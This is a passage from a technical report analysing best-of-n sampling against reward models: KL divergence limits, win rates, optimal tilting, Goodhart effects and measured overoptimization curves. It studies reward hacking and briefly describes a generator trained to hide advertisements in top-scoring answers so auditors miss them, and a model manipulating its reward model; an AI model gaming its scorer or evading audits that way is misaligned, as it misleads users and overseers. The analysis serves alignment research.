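| Rényi, order $\alpha$ | like KL, but with more weight on the largest increases as $\alpha$ grows | $\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1}$ | depends on $\alpha$ |

The forward KL is so much larger because best-of-64 almost never returns an answer from the lower half of the ranking. The ordinary KL averages only over returned answers, so it gives that half almost no weight. Someone worried about lost variety might prefer the forward version. Total variation is the easiest to picture. At n = 10 the limit is 0.70, which best-of-n reaches by raising the share of answers scoring above the 77th percentile from 23% to 92%. For very large $\alpha$, the Rényi limit approaches $\ln n$, because best-of-n can multiply the probability of any event by at most n.

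### Win rate

KL divergence measures the size of the change but not its benefit. A common measure of benefit is the *win rate*, the chance that the scorer ranks the system's answer above a single fresh answer from the generator, with ties counting as half a win.

For best-of-n the calculation needs no integrals. Draw n + 1 answers, give n of them to best-of-n and leave one on its own. Each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the top one, so the lone answer wins with probability $1/(n+1)$ and best-of-n wins with probability

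$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The win rate of best-of-n against a single sample, $n/(n+1)$, is 67% at n = 2, 89% at n = 8 and 98.5% at n = 64. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound when answers can be identical, since identical answers tie. In the two-output example, the win rate never passes 75%, because even when best-of-n returns the better answer nearly every time, the generator also returns it half the time, and each tie counts as half a win. The shortfall is at most $(n-1)\delta/2$, so the win rate formula remains accurate at larger n than the KL formula does.

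The win rate is based on the scorer's own ranking. By this calculation, WebGPT's reward model would score a best-of-64 answer above a single draw about 98% of the time, but people preferred the best-of-64 answer only 68% of the time. Some of that gap comes from people disagreeing with one another, and some from the reward model ranking answers differently from people.

### The best possible trade-off

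One can ask whether another method would get a higher average score for the same KL divergence. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the optimum is unique and has a simple form. Take the generator's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and rescale so that they add up to 1:

$$P_\lambda(y) = \frac{Q(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z}$$

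This is called *exponential tilting*. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the tilt, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, each extra point of score makes an answer about 2.72 times as common relative to the others.

The proof charges a price of $1/\lambda$ for each nat and looks for the distribution $P$ with the highest average score after that charge. Some rearranging gives

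$$\mathbb{E}_P[r] - \frac{1}{\lambda} D(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\lambda} D(P\,\|\,P_\lambda)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $P$. The second is a penalty that is zero only when $P$ equals $P_\lambda$, so the tilted distribution is the best choice. A developer with a fixed limit on KL divergence picks the $\lambda$ that reaches that limit.

Sampling directly from this distribution is infeasible in practice because choosing even the next token would require a sum over every possible continuation (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the model's weights to approach the same distribution. Best-of-n needs only samples, so it is useful to know how closely it approximates that distribution.

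When scores are normally distributed, tilting shifts the whole distribution upward without changing its width, and a KL divergence of $D$ nats raises the mean by exactly $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations. Mroueh proves that no method can raise the mean more at the same divergence when the tails of the score distribution are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average score of best-of-n | Best possible at the same KL |
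|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Scores are in standard deviations above the generator's mean. Best-of-n gets 92% to 94% of the possible gain, and this share rises slowly with n.

Best-of-n does even better when the aim is win rate. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, point out that maximizing win rate means maximizing the average quantile $u$, so the optimum multiplies the generator's probabilities by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$ for some constant $c$. Best-of-n multiplies them by $nu^{n-1}$. At equal KL divergence, the two win rates are never more than one percentage point apart. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum 67.6%.

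Best-of-n is exactly optimal for one kind of score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that best-of-n equals a tilted distribution if and only if the scores have a fixed maximum and thin out exponentially below it. Equivalently, the score is the logarithm of the quantile, up to a shift and a rescaling. This fits Sessa and colleagues' finding that best-of-n maximizes the average log quantile under a KL penalty of strength $1/(n-1)$, which weakens as n grows.

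Yang and colleagues also prove a result about long texts, assuming that the generator picks each text fragment independently and that the score is a sum over fragments. If n grows exponentially with the length of the text, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by the length, goes to zero. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to generators whose next fragment depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Both results have little bearing on ordinary use, since n would have to be astronomically large for a page of text and real scores are rarely sums over fragments. Yang and colleagues' numerical checks are more persuasive. With random probabilities and scores over more than 1,000 outputs, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the optimum for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the gap could be larger but was still below 0.5 nats.

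*Rewind-and-repeat* instead draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a set threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that if a share $w$ of the generator's answers would pass, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/w)$, the win rate is $1 - w/2$ and the average number of draws is $1/w$. Best-of-8 has a KL divergence of 1.20 nats and a win rate of 89%. At the same KL divergence, rewind-and-repeat accepts 30% of answers and has a win rate of only 85%, but it needs 3.3 draws on average instead of eight. With an average of eight draws, its win rate rises to 94% and its KL divergence to 2.08 nats.

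Best-of-n is better for a developer who wants to stay close to the generator's output distribution, and rewind-and-repeat is better for one who wants the highest score from a given amount of computation. But reward-model scores are hard to compare across questions, so a rewind-and-repeat threshold that is strict for one question may be lenient for another.

### Why nats do not compare across methods

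OpenAI's post reports that reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of around 10 nats, on tasks such as summarization, before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. This does not show that the two methods optimize equally strongly, since the post notes that "not all nats are equal".

Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, using the same kind of reward model for each. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same gain in score, and reached a far higher divergence before it began to overoptimize. They suggest that best-of-n searches close to the generator, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model that the last step produced. Without a KL penalty, the divergence from reinforcement learning grew roughly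 with the square of the number of steps.

KL divergence counts every change to the output distribution, whether or not it affects the score. Suppose a model learns during training to open every answer with a phrase that the generator used 1% of the time, and the phrase has no effect on the score. That change alone adds $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, which is more than the total divergence of best-of-64. Best-of-n with fixed scores cannot add divergence of this kind, because it multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Answers with equal scores therefore keep the same relative proportions as in the generator.

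An important change in behaviour can also produce only a small KL divergence. In the earlier table, a top-ranked behaviour goes from 0.1% of answers to 9.5% at n = 100. A system that made only this change would have a KL divergence of 0.34 nats from the original model, about the same as best-of-3. Gao and colleagues note that small, well-targeted changes can greatly alter a model's behaviour with little KL divergence. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods, though it gives clean trends within one method. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, which made it a better common scale.

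Gui and colleagues also object that developers have to estimate a trained model's divergence from a limited number of samples, and training that optimizes against the estimate may exploit its errors. In their experiments, answer length varied widely between trained models in ways the estimated divergence did not reflect. Best-of-n avoids this problem because n limits the divergence without anyone having to measure it.

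### How repetition and turns raise the limit

Choosing once among n finished answers is a mild form of optimization, because the KL divergence from the original output distribution is at most log n. Two common practices remove this limit.

One is to select from a generator that already reproduces the results of selection, as in the earlier case where two rounds of best-of-30 amounted to best-of-900. If a model imitates best-of-n exactly and we take the best of m of its answers, the winner lands at or below quantile $u$ with probability $(u^n)^m = u^{mn}$, which is the distribution of best-of-mn. In the earlier case, each round alone moves its input distribution by 2.43 nats, and together they move the original generator's distribution by 5.80 nats. The total exceeds the sum of the two because the deduction of about one nat applies once instead of twice. If the two stages use different scorers,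 the result no longer equals best-of-mn, but an event can still become up to mn times as common.

Sessa and colleagues turned this into a training method. They train a model to imitate the better of two answers from a reference copy of itself, update the reference, and repeat. Sixteen perfect rounds would give best-of-65,536, or about 10 nats, with each round comparing only two reference answers per prompt. On a summarization task, models trained to imitate a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 stopped improving early, while the repeated version kept raising its score. It got about the same score per nat as the fixed versions, so it scored higher by moving further from the original model. Google has used the method to train several of its open Gemma models.

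The other practice is to select at every turn of an agent's work. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) describes both practices as baselines for a different method. In one, the agent attempts the whole task three times and a second model picks the best attempt. In the other, the agent proposes three actions at each step, the second model picks one, and the agent carries it out. Only that action enters the history from which the agent continues. Bhandari and colleagues use the same per-turn loop for agents working in a computer terminal.

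The KL divergence of a whole transcript is the sum of the average divergences at each turn. The environment adds nothing, because a given action leads to the same responses whether selection or the generator alone chose it. Each turn is a best-of-n choice and so contributes at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which means that T turns can contribute up to

$$T\left(\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}\right)$$

Beirami and colleagues prove the equivalent bound for selecting text block by block. The limit is 60 nats for choosing among eight candidates at each of 50 turns, but 1.2 nats for choosing among eight finished 50-turn attempts, although the two procedures generate 400 actions each. To reach 60 nats by choosing among finished attempts, a developer would need about $4 \times 10^{26}$ of them.

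Few agents will come near 60 nats, because many turns have only one sensible action, and selection changes nothing when all eight candidates are the same. If every turn offered two equally likely actions, the total would be about 33 nats, still far more than a single choice can reach. In practice, Beirami and colleagues report that selecting text in blocks generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples. Selecting in blocks requires a scorer that can judge unfinished work.

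The difference between selecting at every turn and selecting among finished attempts matters most for outcomes that need many steps. Suppose an outcome requires twelve particular actions in a row, each of which the generator chooses 10% of the time and the scorer ranks above the alternatives. A single attempt succeeds with a probability of one in a trillion, and choosing among eight finished attempts raises that to at most eight in a trillion. With best-of-8 at every turn, each step has a 57% chance, and the agent completes all twelve about once in 860 attempts.

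A single drastic action is different, because selection can raise its probability at most n-fold at each turn. If the generator's chance of deleting a database is at most one in a million at every turn, whatever happened before, then best-of-8 over 50 turns deletes it at most 0.04% of the time. But this requires the generator's probability to stay that low in every situation, including situations the developers never tested that selection has steered the agent into.

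## Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

Picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers whose scores are too high. Even if a scorer's errors average out to zero, the top answer out of 100 has probably been overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler analysed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Anyone who picks the highest of several unbiased estimates should expect the chosen option to turn out somewhat worse than estimated. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item's value and so pays too much, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

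### Disappointment without decline

The simplest model treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an independent error. Let both be normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, about 1.41. The best of 100 normal draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's proxy reward averages 3.5. To find how much of that is real, we can use a standard result for normal variables:

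$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true} \mid \text{proxy} = u] = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}\, u$$

When the two variances are equal, half of any score is quality and half is error. The winner's true reward therefore averages 1.8.

| n | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's true reward | True reward with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
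| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The gap between the proxy and the true reward keeps growing, but the true reward never falls. The formula is a straight line with a positive slope, so a higher score always means a better answer on average. A worse scorer makes the slope smaller, but it stays positive. If the error had nine times the variance of the true reward, best-of-100 would gain 0.8 instead of 1.8, and best-of-1,000 would still gain more than best-of-100.

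A developer who knew the variances could halve every score and get an honest estimate of quality, but the same answer would still win.

### What makes the true reward fall

Let $t(u)$ be the average true reward of the answers at quantile $u$ of the proxy ranking. The density of the winner's quantile is $nu^{n-1}$, so the average true reward under best-of-n is

$$\int_0^1 t(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

Raising n puts more weight on the top of the ranking. If $t$ increases with score throughout the ranking, the average can only rise, so it can fall only if higher-scoring answers are worse on average than lower-scoring ones somewhere in the ranking. As n grows without limit, the average approaches the value of $t$ at the very top.

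In the winter example, the scorer ranked polished answers with a badly wrong figure above all others, and we supposed that these made up 5% of the generator's output. Suppose also that a geography teacher gives them 3 out of 10, while the teacher's grades for the other 95% rise steadily from 0 to 10 as the score increases.

| n | Average grade |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 6.9 |
| 25 | 4.8 |
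| 64 | 3.3 |

The grade peaks at n = 5, and from n = 25 onwards a single answer would get a better grade than the selected one. The drop comes from the 5% of answers with the highest scores. The scorer ranks the other 95% perfectly, and its scores rise with the teacher's grades over the generator's whole output.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four.

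The normal model above is an example of *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for a proxy also selects for its noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. When the noise is normal, it only reduces the user's gain.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the proxy is too simple. If people compared answers of 50 to 300 words and mostly preferred the longer one, a reward model might learn that longer is better and give its top score to a rambling 2,000-word answer. The relationship itself can also change. Among ordinary answers, precise figures may indicate that the generator knows the subject, but at the top of the ranking most of them may be invented. The winter example is a case of extremal Goodhart.

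*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention. If well-informed answers tend to be long, picking the longest of ten existing answers will tend to pick a well-informed one. But telling the generator to write at least 500 words adds length without adding knowledge, so length stops being a sign of knowledge. Plain best-of-n never edits an answer, so it can't cause this failure by itself, but a developer can cause it by rewriting the prompt to imitate the winning answers.

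Gao and colleagues use the term "causal Goodhart" more loosely. In their example, a reward model has learned to favour length because a common cause, such as informativeness, makes answers both longer and better. Selecting answers by that model's score then gives longer answers that are no better, and they expect the result to look like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions it would be regressional or extremal, because selecting on a mistaken causal belief makes those effects worse without creating a new one.

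In *adversarial* Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant describe it, someone with different goals knows how the selection works and uses it to reach them. Suppose the supplier of a generator wants to advertise a product, and trains the model to mention it only in answers good enough to score in the top 1%. The advertisement appears in 1% of answers, so an auditor might miss it, but a customer who uses best-of-100 gets it 63% of the time.

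The generator could in principle manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they had measured might not hold once models could.

### Light and heavy tails of error

Even independent errors can make the true reward fall if they are sometimes enormous. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, as with many financial losses. Otherwise the tail is *light*, as with a normal distribution. If the sum of two heavy-tailed draws is huge, most likely one of them was huge, whereas two normal draws with a huge sum were most likely both fairly large.

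A score is a sum of this kind, with true reward as one part and error as the other. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what happens to the true reward of answers whose score exceeds a threshold as the threshold rises, which is close to what best-of-n does as n grows. They assume that error and true reward are independent, and prove two results:

- If the error's tail falls off fast enough, as a normal tail does, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of the selected answers grows without limit.
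- If the error has a heavy tail and the true reward a sufficiently lighter one, the average true reward of the selected answers returns to the generator's own average. All that selection has then achieved nothing, a result Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

To see the difference, we keep the true reward normally distributed and change only the distribution of the error. In the last column, the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

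| Score | Expected true reward, normal error | Expected true reward, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.1 |

When the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, roughly one answer in 1,000 scores above 10, which would practically never happen with normal errors. Above 10, expected quality halves each time the score doubles.

In this example, the true reward falls back towards the average but not below it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

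Limiting KL divergence from the generator is also a weaker safeguard when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a system can then reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying within any small KL divergence of the generator, by producing an answer with an enormous score very rarely.

They also looked at real reward models and found light tails, or at least no clear sign of heavy ones. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model wrote 16,000 short texts, and their scores from the Starling reward model were approximately normal. Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but the chat model would write it only about once in $10^{582}$ draws, so best-of-n would never find it.

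This is reassuring about tails, but the two theorems also assume independence, which Kwa and colleagues say "seems to be violated in practice". They add that the obvious ways to weaken this assumption make the results false. In the winter example, no error is more than a few points, but the wrong answers have the largest errors because polish and invention go together. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formalization that does not assume independence.

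### How many times the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues set the tails aside and prove that, as n grows, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They assume that every answer has a different score and that the true reward is bounded and non-negative. They also require two properties of the selection method. Raising its setting, here n, must favour higher-scoring answers over lower-scoring ones at every point in the ranking, and the rate at which an answer's frequency grows or shrinks in response must increase with its score. Best-of-n has both properties. For example, going from n = 10 to n = 20 multiplies the frequency of answers at quantile $u$ by $2u^{10}$, which rises with $u$.

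This leaves four regimes, which depend on how the true reward changes with the score at each end of the ranking.

| Regime | Near the bottom, higher scores mean | Near the top, higher scores mean | Effect of raising n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | better answers | better answers | steady gain |
| Reward hacking | better answers | worse answers | gain, then loss |
| Reward grokking | worse answers | better answers | loss, then gain |
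| Immediate decline | worse answers | worse answers | steady loss |

The theorem is too strong as stated. Its proof applies a classical result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n. A counterexample is a true reward of 1 for answers between the 30th and 80th percentiles of the proxy and for those in the top 1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is 0.51 at n = 1, 0.57 at n = 2, 0.18 at n = 15 and 0.63 at n = 100, so it rises, falls and then rises again.

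The curve changes direction no more often than $t(u)$ does, so it turns at most once if the true reward turns at most once as the score rises. Many scorers may meet this condition, but a developer who has seen the true reward peak and decline can't be sure that it won't recover at larger n. They also can't be sure that a curve still rising at n = 100 won't fall later.

The table also describes the whole curve, including values of n below 1, which can't be used in practice. If the true reward follows a parabola along the ranking, best-of-2 beats a single draw only when the peak lies above the median score. When the peak is below the median, the table still classifies the regime as reward hacking, but the user sees only the decline.

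### Correct and incorrect answers compete

The same problem arises when answers are simply right or wrong. Best-of-n then succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one, as *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) points out. If a share $p$ of the generator's answers is correct, n draws contain about $np$ correct candidates and $n(1-p)$ incorrect ones.

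Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are each normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. For large n, the highest of n draws from either group is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above that group's mean. The advantage from a larger standard deviation therefore keeps growing with n, while the advantage from a higher mean stays fixed. When n is large enough, the top score almost always comes from the group with the more variable scores, whatever the means.

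Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy exactly when a random correct answer has more than a 50% chance of outscoring a random incorrect one, which for normal scores means $\mu_c > \mu_w$. So if correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones have more variable scores, accuracy will rise at first and then fall towards zero as n grows. The other combinations of mean and variance give the other three shapes in the table above.

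To estimate where the wrong answers catch up, Yano and colleagues set the two maxima equal:

$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

Solving for n gives

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

The result is extremely sensitive to the gap in standard deviations. With a gap of 1 between the means:

| Gap in standard deviations | $n^*$ |
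|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 259 |
| 0.2 | about 268,000 |

Two scorers that look almost the same in a small test could therefore behave very differently at n = 100.

Yano and colleagues describe $n^*$ as the rough scale of the crossover rather than the best n, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct. The correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the incorrect answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The formula gives $n^* = 23$. Calculated directly, accuracy rises from 50% for a single answer to about 67% at n = 8, then falls to 65% at n = 23, 56% at n = 100 and under 40% at n = 1,000. The formula also ignores $p$, although a generator that is rarely right produces far fewer correct candidates to choose from.

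It seems plausible that incorrect answers often have more variable scores than correct ones, since there are many ways to be wrong and some wrong answers sound excellent. Yano and colleagues report this pattern for most of the reward models they tested. Their analysis also qualifies that of Kwa and colleagues, because a heavy tail of high scores does no harm if the answers in it are correct.

Even when the chance of failure approaches zero as n grows, it may do so slowly. With a perfect checker, it shrinks exponentially in n. With an imperfect scorer and normally distributed scores, Yano and colleagues find that it shrinks more slowly, roughly as a power of n.

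### Scorers that only accept or reject

A test suite or a yes-or-no judge produces no extreme scores for selection to favor, but it still accepts some wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates and fails if there are none.

Let $p$ be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, $\tau$ the chance that the scorer accepts a correct answer and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability $a = \tau p$, and accepted at all with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. The chance that the system returns a correct answer is

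$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^n\right)$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the scorer accepts at least one candidate, and $a/s$ is the chance that an accepted candidate is correct. As $n$ grows, the bracketed term approaches 1 but $a/s$ stays the same, so $a/s$ is the upper limit on the chance of selecting a correct answer.

Suppose a generator solves a programming problem 10% of the time, and a test suite passes 90% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. Then $a$ is 0.09, $s$ is 0.135, and the ceiling is 67%. At n = 10, at least one program is correct 65% of the time, but the system succeeds only 51% of the time. At n = 100, the candidates almost certainly include a correct program, but the system still succeeds only 67% of the time. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise the ceiling to 91%.

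The ceiling is much lower on hard problems. If only 1% of the generator's attempts are correct, the same test suite gives a ceiling of 15%, because wrong programs that pass outnumber correct ones. False positives therefore do the most damage when single attempts usually fail, which is when best-of-n is most attractive.

Selecting by majority vote can stall in the same way. Iyengar reports that on a set of competition mathematics problems, the share for which Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model produces at least one correct sample reaches 98%, while the accuracy of majority voting stays near 43%.

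Asking more judges doesn't always help either. Suppose each judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time. One in ten wrong answers is misleading, and each judge accepts those 80% of the time and never accepts the others. A majority of three judges accepts 97% of correct answers, up from 90% with one judge, but it also accepts 9% of wrong ones, up from 8%. If 10% of candidates are correct, the ceiling drops from 56% to 55%. Iyengar proves that extra judges lower the ceiling exactly when they raise false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

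When the scorer gives graded scores and the system returns the top-scoring answer, the limit is the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range, which is the value $t(u)$ approaches there. This share may be higher or lower than $a/s$, the average among accepted answers.

### Whether best-of-n makes good use of a flawed scorer

If every scorer has errors, one can ask whether some other method would lose less to them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, conclude that one would. They measure a scorer's quality by its average squared error over the generator's ordinary output, and call its square root $\varepsilon$. They compare the true reward of best-of-n with that of a better reference system. Apart from constants, the shortfall is at most

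$$\frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C$ measures how much more common the reference system's answers are than in the generator's output. The first term shrinks as n grows, because good answers become more likely to appear among the candidates. The second grows, because selection can make the scorer's worst errors up to n times as common.

A scorer with a tiny mean squared error can still often pick overrated answers when n is large. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1 and the scorer is exact except for one answer in 10,000, which it overrates by a full point and ranks first. The mean squared error is 0.0001, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Best-of-100 returns an overrated answer 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time.

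At the best possible n, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot improve on this in general. Other methods can reach a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the two rates give about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to a developer having to raise n to find good answers but lower it to avoid the scorer's errors. A well-chosen n does reach the better rate when no answer is vastly more common in the reference system's output than in the generator's.

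Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach the opposite conclusion, but the two results are compatible because they use different measures. Sriraman and Block judge a scorer by how often it puts two ordinary answers in the wrong order, and they judge success by win rate under the true reward. With these measures, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that works by sampling and scoring, up to a logarithmic factor.

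They defend their choice by arguing that reward models learn from comparisons, so nobody observes a numerical true reward, and it's unclear in what sense one exists. Doubling all the scores also changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-n picks. The earlier proof relied on rare answers with a very high true reward, which hardly affect a win rate. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures of success are the same, and both analyses find best-of-n optimal with a well-chosen n.

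Which result matters depends on the use. For everyday chat, where people choose between two decent answers, win rate seems the better measure. It works badly when a few answers matter far more than the rest, because it counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one as one loss each. A system that gave better medical advice than the generator 99 times and fatal advice once would have a win rate of 99%.

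The decline at large n remains in both analyses. Sriraman and Block's bound on the harm from misordered answers grows in proportion to n. If the scorer misorders one ordinary pair in 20, the bound reaches one half at n = 10, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Both papers propose modified versions of best-of-n that avoid the decline. The plain method depends on choosing n well, but Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

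## What experiments have measured

To find where the decline starts, researchers check the selected answers against something more trustworthy than the scorer, such as people, a large reward model or, for some questions, a known answer.

### Early evidence from summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models, small by current standards, to summarize Reddit posts. To test how far they could optimize against a reward model before its judgments became useless, they ran reinforcement learning with several different KL penalties and had people compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model tended to favour the summaries that people liked less.

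Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to compare three reward models and ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. They chose best-of-n because it is simple and depends only on the order of the scores, so they could compare scorers that use different scales. Summary quality peaked at a smaller n under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and at a much lower level.

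ROUGE agreed with people on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models not trained on human feedback, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, between summaries from a model that was. A scorer can therefore be less accurate on the better outputs that best-of-n selection relies on it to compare than on ordinary ones.

### One pool of samples for every n

Measuring the true reward of best-of-1,000 directly takes 1,000 answers for a single data point, and best-of-500 then takes 500 more. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues used a method that needs fewer answers. They drew N answers to a question once, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest, and averaged the true reward of best-of-n over every possible set of n answers from that pool.

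Nobody has to list the sets. Sort the pool by score, from $S_1$ (lowest) to $S_N$ (highest). The answer $S_i$ wins a set of n if the set contains it and the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ answers below it. There are $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ such sets out of $\binom{N}{n}$, so the estimate is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, R(S_i)$$

where $R$ is the true reward. The estimate is unbiased, because each set of n is itself a fair run of best-of-n.

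Ordered from highest-scoring to lowest, the eight winter answers from the start of this report might get grades of 3, 9, 8, 7, 6, 3, 1 and 0 out of 10 from the geography teacher.

| n | Weight on each answer, highest-scoring first | Estimated grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 each, out of 8 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, out of 28 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 35, 20, 10, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0, out of 70 | 5.7 |
| 8 | everything on the first | 3.0 |

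Eight grades are enough to draw the whole curve, including its peak at n = 3. But the estimate for n = 8 depends on only one grade, so researchers average over many questions and prefer a pool much larger than n. The curves also look smooth no matter how noisy the data are, because neighbouring values of n put similar weights on the same answers.

Nakano and colleagues used their validation reward model for $R$, and the estimates predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected the estimates to become too optimistic at larger n, where selection would start to overoptimize the validation model too.

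### A formula for the rise and fall

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used the same estimator to fit a formula to the whole curve. This takes far more measurements than people could provide, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The model came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models on the rest, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they generated answers with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, selected the one with the highest proxy score and scored it with the gold model. They scaled the gold scores so that the generator's answers had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

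Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the best-of-n output and the generator's. The gold score of the winners followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how quickly overoptimization eats into it. Gao and colleagues chose this form because it fitted the data, not because a theory implied it. The curve is a parabola, and its peak is where the slope is zero:

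$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} \quad \text{and} \quad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The gain falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the distance is twice its value at the peak and the KL divergence is therefore four times its value there.

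The values in this table are only illustrative, but they show how sensitive the best n is.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | KL at the peak (nats) | Best n | Gold score at the peak | n at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 | about 200 billion |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.56 | about 12 | 0.63 | about 1,400 |

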